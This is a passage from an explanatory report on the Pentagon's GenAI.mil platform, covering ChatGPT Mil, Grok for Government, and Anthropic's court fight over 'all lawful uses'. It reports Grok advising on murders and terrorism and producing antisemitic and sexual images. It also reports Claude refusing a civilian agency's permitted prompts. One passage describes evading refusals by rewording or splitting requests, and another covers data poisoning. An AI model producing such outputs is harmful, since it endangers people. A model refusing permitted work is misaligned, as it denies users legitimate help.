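However, the limit on data means an officer can't lawfully paste a secret strike plan or a classified intelligence report into ChatGPT Mil, and most targeting depends on such material. The department also has less reason to use the site beyond its intended purpose, since it announced a separate effort in May to put commercial models on classified networks for operational decisions.

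But much of the work that supports combat is unclassified. The OpenAI official who spoke to Nextgov thought logisticians at the combatant commands, which run US military operations, would be "a natural audience" for ChatGPT Mil. They might use it to draft transport requirements or to reconcile reports on supplies and maintenance. People would disagree about whether arranging trucks to carry ammunition to a unit that is fighting is combat support or office work. The officials did not say how they would distinguish the two.

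OpenAI's own principles don't supply the missing rule. OpenAI said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that they apply to its existing work with the department, which should include GenAI.mil. The principles forbid some uses, including mass domestic surveillance, but they "do not categorically exclude" offensive and defensive military operations. OpenAI also said it would give heightened scrutiny to systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. The officials' comments to reporters in August were therefore stricter than anything in these documents. But those comments described what the officials wanted, and a later official could want something else without changing a rule.

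### OpenAI's changing rules on military work

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies appeared to rule out customers like the Pentagon. They prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). That day, the company published a rewritten policy that omitted "military and warfare" but still prohibited using its service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example.

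OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable document, then later gave a more specific reason. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on cybersecurity tools for open-source software, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

This was partly true. The Intercept read the old wording as excluding any official use by the Defense Department. But the policy listed military work as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and filling out a travel form carries no such risk. OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce the ban. The Intercept also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's service that suggested US military personnel were already using it for paperwork. Even so, OpenAI could have written an exception for cybersecurity and office work,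 but it removed the whole phrase without announcing the change.

Experts who reviewed the new policy for The Intercept worried about what it would allow. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer specializing in the safety of autonomous systems, thought OpenAI had replaced a test of safety with one of legality. She said that much of what armies do is lawful, and that language models are too inaccurate to be trusted with it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected the company to support military operations as long as it could say it wasn't developing weapons. She called that distinction "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, found the new wording vague and doubted that OpenAI had a clear plan for enforcing it.

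Khlaaf's point has held up well. Two years later, OpenAI put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for "all lawful uses", which is a plain test of legality. OpenAI had already started the business it calls OpenAI for Government with a contract in June 2025. The department's August release traced ChatGPT Mil to a partnership made in 2025, so the relationship was well under way by the February announcement.

The July 2026 principles went further than Suchman had predicted. In January 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company disallowed any use of its technology to develop or use weapons or to injure people, "including by the military". By July 2026, the company accepted that some protective uses involve force, and it objected to force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability".

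This standard requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions in which a system operates, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, but they don't have to approve each action. A commander might satisfy it by authorizing a system to attack one kind of vehicle in a defined area for two hours. OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case and build up precedents, as courts do under common law. It called the document an "evolution" in its approach and attributed the change to developments in AI, safeguards and threats from abroad.

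OpenAI says the principles are consistent with the restrictions in its February agreement for classified networks, which bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of that contract's wording. NOTUS pointed out that the launch announcement for ChatGPT Mil did not specify whether the same restrictions apply there. The July statement suggests that OpenAI thinks its principles apply to ChatGPT Mil. Whether the department agreed to that in the GenAI.mil contract matters more, because a company's principles don't bind its customer.

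### The arguments over taking part

In February, OpenAI argued that the people who defend the country should have the best tools available. It also wrote that democracies need to learn how AI can prevent conflict, and that by joining GenAI.mil it could "help shape the technical norms" for AI in government. In July it added that elected governments, rather than a small group of private companies, should set the limits on government use of AI. The company also warned that authoritarian states would have the technology whether or not democracies did.

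The argument about elected governments is serious, since nobody voted for OpenAI. But the company applies it only in part, reserving the right to choose its partners, refuse certain uses and end a partnership if a government persistently acts against its principles. It also admits that existing laws and oversight may not anticipate the risks of AI, and says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses. Until Congress passes such laws, a policy of leaving the decision to democratic institutions leaves it mostly to the Pentagon.

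Suchman's objection applies even to the most routine paperwork. The Intercept similarly wrote in 2024 that a chatbot that only processes equipment orders would still be helping an institution "whose main purpose is lethality". OpenAI would presumably agree with that description and say that a democracy is entitled to an effective army. People who reject that argument won't find ChatGPT Mil acceptable under any safeguards. For those who accept it, the questions are about accuracy and limits, and office work is the easiest use to defend.

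The best argument for ChatGPT Mil may be a practical one. Staff who like ChatGPT at home are likely to want it at work, and some will use it without permission. In June the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned that such "shadow AI" could leak data, according to NOTUS. An approved version gives staff a safer tool for sensitive documents. It won't stop all unauthorized use, particularly if the approved model is several months behind the one on their phones.

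Little is known about what OpenAI's employees thought. TechRadar wrote that the company agreed to the GenAI.mil deal "after months of internal deliberation". For the July principles, OpenAI said it held listening sessions across the company, consulted staff from research, safety and policy, and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. It did not say in its announcement what objections employees raised or whether it changed anything in response.

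The outside experts who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine in February supported wider access to AI but had reservations about how people would use it. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, worried that staff would put information into systems not designed for it, since they can't get it back out. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected the tools to become some of the most used in the department but also saw "a risk of overconfidence in them".

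OpenAI accepts much of this. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy and a former acting Pentagon policy chief, said a "workforce transformation" would be necessary to keep people in charge of final decisions, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). In its principles, the company warns that reviewers may defer to a model's answers or lack the time to assess them. On GenAI.mil, it is mainly up to the user who asked the question to notice a bad answer. OpenAI suggests audit logs and software that detects misuse as additional checks for high-risk work, but it has not said whether ChatGPT Mil has either. It also concedes that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive settings.

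## xAI's Grok, announced in 2025 and available in August 2026

The Pentagon announced Grok for GenAI.mil seven weeks before it announced ChatGPT, but staff got both on the same day. In the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, officials said they had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and were aiming to add Grok in "early 2026". GenAI.mil was 13 days old when the Pentagon made the announcement on December 22, 2025, the date given by Chu (2025) in *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*.

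In the January speech in which he criticized models that "won't allow you to fight wars", Hegseth said Grok would "go live later this month" and thanked Musk, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In February, some news outlets listed Grok as already on the site, as his schedule would have led them to expect. Grok became available on August 31, seven months later than Hegseth had promised and 252 days after the first announcement.

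The department did not explain the delay when it launched Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI at the start of February, and a change of owner can slow a government contract. In March, Musk said Grok was so flawed that it had to be "rebuilt from the foundations up", and a new version didn't finish training until late May, Gizmodo reported. Neither event fully explains the delay, because by June the military was using a government version of Grok in its targeting software. ChatGPT was also late to arrive, which suggests that problems with the site caused some of the delay.

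### xAI, SpaceX and Starshield AI

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public. The AI business now goes by SpaceXAI. But the department's launch release names the supplier as Starshield AI, which was new to most readers.

Starshield is older than Starshield AI. SpaceX's *Starshield* describes it as a secured satellite network for governments, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) lists target tracking, reconnaissance and missile warning among its capabilities. SpaceX's June filing still defined Starshield only as a satellite network and called the company's Grok product for governments "xAI Gov". SpaceX therefore seems to have put the government version of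 Grok under the Starshield name during the summer, probably because military buyers already knew the name. The department did not say whether Starshield AI is a separate legal company. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had signed a contract with Starshield AI more than a year earlier, but xAI announced that contract under its own name.

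The merger with SpaceX probably made xAI a more stable supplier of Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses.

It also weakens officials' argument that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock". A third chatbot does make it easier to leave Google or OpenAI. But the Pentagon already buys launches and satellite services from SpaceX, and Musk expected to hold about 82% of the company's votes after the share sale, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the filing. A falling-out with him could affect rockets, satellites and Grok at the same time.

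### What Grok for Government offers

Grok for Government is accredited for CUI at Level 5, like the other two models. The Department of War listed "deep-thinking inference" first among its features, along with three reasoning modes called Auto, Fast and Expert. The department didn't define the modes, but they appear to control how much the model reasons before answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which can help it detect inconsistent figures, but each step takes time and computing power. Presumably, Fast uses fewer steps, Expert allows more, and Auto lets the software choose.

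The fast mode is enough for shortening a paragraph. The expert mode is better suited to comparing prices and delivery dates across a dozen bids. Extra reasoning can't make up for bad information, though. If the folder contains last year's bids, the model will compare last year's prices.

The other features are customizable workspaces, projects like those in ChatGPT, and "playbooks" that staff can save and reuse. The department said playbooks "capture and scale institutional knowledge", which could be useful because its members change jobs every few years and take their know-how with them.

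The department named market research for acquisition staff as one task for Grok. Before an office buys portable generators, for example, it needs to know who makes them, whether an ordinary commercial model will do and what other buyers have paid. An experienced buyer could save those questions and the layout of the final report as a playbook, which a successor could reuse when buying water pumps. Playbooks are similar to ChatGPT's custom GPTs, and mistakes in a playbook would spread in the same way.

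The other named task was supply chain management. Grok's usefulness for this depends largely on whether it can read the military's own supply records, which the department did not address. If it can't, a logistician has to upload the stock figures, and Grok's answers will be only as current as the upload. The department promised "immediate productivity gains" from Grok but published no measurements to support this.

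### Whether it uses posts from X

In December, the department said "real-time global insights" from X would give Grok's users "a decisive information advantage". Its August release did not mention X, and neither did *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Lopez and Jamison, 2026), which described Grok's features. Grok most likely launched without live access to X, since the department had already advertised the feature and had good reason to do so again. Nobody has confirmed this, and officials could still add the feature.

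Posts from X may affect the answers anyway. In its filing, SpaceX calls X a "data engine" for its AI, so Grok has probably learned from posts during training. A user can't trace a claim learned this way because it has no citation.

Live access would be most useful for fast-moving events. Suppose an earthquake hits a foreign port and a logistician needs to know whether ships can still unload there. Someone on the dock might post a photograph within minutes, hours before any official notice. But other people might post pictures of a different earthquake, and thousands of accounts repeat them. A model that treats a claim as confirmed because many accounts repeat it would report that the port had been destroyed.

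SpaceX acknowledges part of the problem in the filing, where it notes that its count of daily posts may include some generated by AI and its count of accounts may include fake, spam or bot accounts. A foreign government that wanted American ships to avoid the port could arrange for many such posts. Gemini's web grounding has its own accuracy problems, but Google at least selects the pages in its restricted index. Staff could use posts from X as leads to check against other sources, but the promised "decisive" advantage was always doubtful because America's adversaries can read X too.

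### Failures of the public chatbot

xAI announced its Pentagon contract on July 14, 2025, when its chatbot had just been in the news for praising Hitler, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, later listed this and other failures in a letter to Hegseth. The dates below are those of the news reports that Warren (2026) cited.

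| Reported | What happened | Could it happen on GenAI.mil? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok gave advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks | Yes, if the government version has the same weak refusals, but users are identifiable |
| July 2025 | Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" | Possibly, depending on the cause |
| August 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of private chats turned up on Google | Unlikely in the same way, since the site is closed to the public |
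| January 2026 | Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children | Not with the announced features, which don't include image generation |

French authorities opened an inquiry after more offensive comments in November 2025, and the European Union's data privacy office began investigating X over the sexualized images in February, according to NBC News' *Warren demands Hegseth detail xAI's access to classified networks*. A British member of Parliament has since filed a court claim over images of her, SecureWorld (2026) reported. SpaceX told investors to expect hundreds of millions of dollars in legal costs from disputes including these, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*.

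### Warren's two letters

Warren first wrote to Hegseth on September 10, 2025, three months before GenAI.mil opened. She warned that Grok's misinformation and offensive output "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI*. She also questioned how xAI had won its contract. Musk had left the government in May after leading its cost-cutting effort, and xAI got the contract in July. A former defense employee told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group of AI suppliers. This justifies asking how officials chose xAI, but it doesn't prove favoritism, since three competitors got contracts with the same ceiling.

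Her second letter, dated March 15, 2026, was about an agreement to use Grok in classified systems. It drew heavily on a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had reviewed Grok and found security concerns that didn't apply to other models. The Journal had also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI circulated memos about Grok's safety and then resigned, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

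Warren asked for the agreement, the department's communications with Musk and a summary of the agencies' concerns. She also asked whether the department had tested Grok as it tests its other purchases, and what would keep the model from contributing to targeting mistakes. She set a deadline of March 30.

### How the department and the company have defended Grok

The department made its strongest public defense of Grok in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI, accusing it of illegally running dozens of gas turbines to power a data center. In June, the Justice Department sided with xAI and submitted a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley called Grok a "critical national security" tool and said the military's ability to do its job would suffer if xAI couldn't keep improving it, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely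 role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He said staff were using it in the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, for work that included targeting, intelligence and recruitment.

Stanley's statement confirmed that Grok was part of an operational system. Warren had asked about this three months earlier. The statement did not address her questions about safeguards.

Stanley also described American forces striking 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, and praised the efficiency that Grok had made possible. Common Dreams took this to mean that Grok had enabled the strikes. As quoted in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley credited Maven as a whole, which had originally run on Anthropic's Claude. He didn't explain what Grok had done. News of the agreement to use Grok on classified systems came out on February 23,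 days before the war began, so there was little time to build Grok into the software. Stanley was also trying to persuade a judge to keep the turbines running, which gave him a reason to emphasize Grok's importance.

When Grok joined GenAI.mil in August, a department official told Vincent that having several American models would let troops "act with confidence" and that the department was moving "at wartime speed". Those are reasons to want more than one supplier soon, but they don't address the complaints about Grok.

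xAI has defended itself mainly on privacy. When it introduced business versions of Grok in December 2025, it promised not to train its models on customers' data and said it had built in security from the start, according to TechInformed's *SpaceX merges with xAI as FCC reviews orbital data center satellite filing*. Musk dismissed an action by Paris prosecutors as "a political attack". SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the August launch, according to Gizmodo's *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 'Warfighters'*.

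### What the government version inherits

SecureWorld asked whether military versions really differ from commercial ones or "simply inherit the same underlying model risks". Stanley partly answered this when he swore that the Grok Gov Model is one of the "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. He was describing the model in Maven, and the department has not said whether GenAI.mil uses the same one. But its December announcement promised systems based on the Grok family, so the two models probably have a lot in common.

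A supplier can give a government version different instructions, filters and data storage without retraining the underlying model. NBC News reported that Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 followed a technical update. A government version with its own instructions would be unaffected if the update changed only the public chatbot's instructions, but it could have the same fault if the problem came from training.

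In either case, xAI should have caught the faulty update before releasing it. GenAI.mil will need updates too, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline leaves little time to check them. Accreditation covers only security, so it wouldn't necessarily catch a similar fault.

The warning about data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on to make its answers wrong, applies more directly. People who had reviewed Grok "in the government setting" told the Wall Street Journal that it was more susceptible to this than other models, so the complaint was not only about the public chatbot. Live access to X would make the risk more serious, because anyone with an account could add to the data.

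The National Security Agency's concerns are harder to assess because its review is classified. The agency normally helps test models for Level 5, and Grok has since passed, so either xAI fixed the problems or officials decided they were acceptable for unclassified work. The department could settle much of this question by publishing test results for Grok for Government, but it included none in the launch announcement.

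## Anthropic's Claude and the dispute over permitted uses

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, its side panel listed Anthropic's Claude as coming soon. Of the four models the Pentagon had planned for the site, only Claude never arrived. Security approval was not the obstacle. The government had authorized Claude for Impact Level 5 work in June 2025, more than a year before ChatGPT opened on the site, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had also received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and defense and intelligence agencies had used its models since 2024.

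The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over a contract term, and it began before the public heard of GenAI.mil. Talks about putting Claude on the platform started in the fall of 2025. By December 4, five days before the launch, the two sides were negotiating over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

### What "all lawful uses" means

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models, listing things customers agree not to do. Under an "all lawful uses" term, the military may use the model for anything the law allows, and the vendor can't add further limits. The Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall that it had to accept this term to be on GenAI.mil, and that the term would also cover the department's contractors and subcontractors.

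Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, turned this demand, which the department had been pressing on Anthropic for months, into a general rule. In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order presumably left the Pentagon's negotiators much less room to compromise.

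The term "all lawful uses" doesn't settle what is lawful, which the department's own lawyers decide in the first instance. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will do what it is asked, because its training can make it refuse requests that the contract allows. OpenAI accepted the term for GenAI.mil but kept some guardrails in its model.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Its policy for military customers was already looser than the commercial one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The second limit covers systems that identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and fire, all without a person deciding.

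Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael. He said Anthropic refused the weapons use mainly because training and testing had convinced the company that Claude could not yet do this work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law never addressed. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

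The first reason is the stronger one for a vendor to give, because Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and a better model could one day remove the objection. The surveillance argument is mostly about current law, on which an AI company has no special authority. But the Pentagon's term does have a weakness here. Congress may never have considered what a government could do with cheap, automatic analysis of millions of records, in which case "lawful" may only mean that nobody has prohibited such analysis yet.

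Anthropic's third reason did not depend on test results. The company told the court that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. But he said the department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. Three days later he wrote publicly that the company's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

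Part of this argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, the president appoints the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, so a company that forbids something those laws allow is replacing elected officials' judgment with its own. OpenAI later made much the same point in explaining why it works with the military.

Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty in planning that arises when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point about the wording, because "mass" surveillance and "autonomous" warfare both need interpretation, and a commander can't wait during an operation for two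 sets of lawyers to agree on a definition.

As an example of how this could go wrong, Michael said that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be unworkable in combat. However, the call was an offer to relax the rule. Without it, there would have been no exception, and planners would have known that in advance.

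One reply to the complaint about a veto is that Anthropic was deciding what it would sell Claude for, and the Pentagon could buy another model to do the same work. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The argument that the Pentagon could switch was weaker in February than it is now, because Claude was deeply embedded in the military's classified systems and replacing it would take months. In the meantime, Anthropic's terms did limit what the military could do on those systems.

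### A lawful use that a vendor forbids

Suppose a military command wants to know whether anyone is watching its bases. It buys phone location records for half a million people who live nearby from a data broker, and an analyst asks an AI model to reconstruct each person's movements and flag anything unusual. Assume the department's lawyers have approved this as legal, but Anthropic would call it mass surveillance of Americans. The records are unclassified, so the analyst could in principle do the work on a platform like GenAI.mil.

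If the department had bought Claude on Anthropic's terms, the project would breach the contract. The person most likely to stop it would be a government lawyer or contracting officer who had read the terms and told the command to use something else. Anthropic could do very little at that stage. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found that the limits for military customers were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down once the military has it. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software that records them can't block anything.

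So Anthropic would have to learn about the project from a leak, a lawsuit or an official's admission. It could then complain, sue over the breach or decline to supply the next model, but the analyst would probably have finished by then.

Under "all lawful uses", the contract permits the same project, so a vendor that found out about it could not claim a breach. The remaining checks are public. A department lawyer can withhold approval, an inspector general can investigate, Congress can change the law, and a court can rule on it. The residents could sue only if they knew someone had profiled them.

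The model might also refuse the request under either contract, since refusals come from training and don't depend on what the parties have signed. A refusal can stop the analyst before any work begins, but it is an unreliable check because the analyst may be able to reword the request, divide it into harmless-looking parts, or try another model. Refusals can also stop work that everyone wants done. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

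The practical difference between the contracts is thus smaller than the public argument suggested. Anthropic's terms would give a cautious official a reason to say no and the company a legal claim afterward, but they wouldn't let the company shut the model off.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This deal, which covers classified networks, bans using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, a restriction close to one the Pentagon had just rejected.

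The explanation may depend on whether that limit goes beyond existing rules. If it only restates what law and department policy already require, the military gives up nothing by agreeing to it, and it is consistent with "all lawful uses". If it forbids something that would otherwise be legal, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. The location project would be a good test of any similar limit on surveillance. A clause that bans unlawful surveillance would allow the project, because the department's lawyers have already called it lawful.

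Amodei was the harshest critic. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published and the government later used in court, he called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He also called much of what they had said about the deal "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost a major customer, so his view needs independent support. Some OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic against the government, joining Google employees in a court brief that they filed in a personal capacity.

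A safety layer is usually software that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. If OpenAI's works that way, it could interrupt an operation more directly than Anthropic's contract terms could. The Pentagon's fear that a model will stop at the wrong moment would then apply at least as much to OpenAI, the supplier it chose.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

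President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received its designation letter the same day.

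Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed as part of | A defense law for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
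| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Lin blocked the government's measures while the case before her continued. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database. As a result, only one of the designations applied to Anthropic for most of the year.

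### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on August 27, four days before ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied mainly on what officials had written. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

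The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after he turned down the contract. Lin wasn't persuaded. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the product and cleared the company for secret work. Nobody in the department had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

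Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the wording of Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting "stubbornly" on a contract term. The government had also skipped required steps. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so.

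In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the danger of a corrupted update. But Anthropic can't update a model that is already in use. It has to train a replacement, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it.

At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that such tests aren't enough because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", ABC News reported. The worry is reasonable, since no one can try every possible prompt, but it applies equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model of this kind, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

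### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, the appeals court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

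The two courts described the overseas episode very differently. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, but the company did nothing to prevent that use. Amodei then told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection, so on those facts the uncertainty was real but brief.

Much of the decision depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority took the word to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

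Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor poses a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The text supports each side in part. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the acts it listed, which suggests that the others don't need a bad motive. But the list starts with sabotage, and readers would normally expect "otherwise manipulate" to mean something similar. Henderson is right about the consequences. If a company licensed mapping software to the Army for 500 users and the program blocked the 501st, the company would be controlling how its product works to deny someone its use, and doing so for money. The secretary would still have to find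 that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but courts rarely second-guess such findings.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The two laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each one covers, but they can't easily both be right about motive, since Hegseth made the two designations together. Lin had the better evidence of what officials were thinking in February, while the majority's account explains why the break came when it did.

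### What is still in force

The Section 4713 designation stands, so the Pentagon may refuse to contract with Anthropic and may stop its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on defense work. Lin's ruling removed the other designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company. Government lawyers had already admitted that no law authorized Hegseth's order.

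Claude is still available outside the Pentagon's own contracts, and contractors can use it for their other customers. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said during Lin's case that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The Justice Department has not necessarily conceded the same under Section 4713. The exclusion has also been incomplete inside the Pentagon. News reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

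Both cases may continue. The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but the parties put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported that the government was expected to fight her August decision too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's entry shows that the case was still open in mid-November.

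Legal commentators have given Anthropic some encouragement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

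A court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude on GenAI.mil. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic never asked the courts to make the department buy anything. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials would still have to insist on "any lawful use", and Anthropic would have to accept that term before Claude could join the platform.

### Moving classified systems off Claude

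On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, which would have been September 1. Lin's March 26 order suspended the measures against Anthropic but left the department free to switch suppliers, and it continued to do so. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the military's targeting software, had stopped using Claude months earlier.

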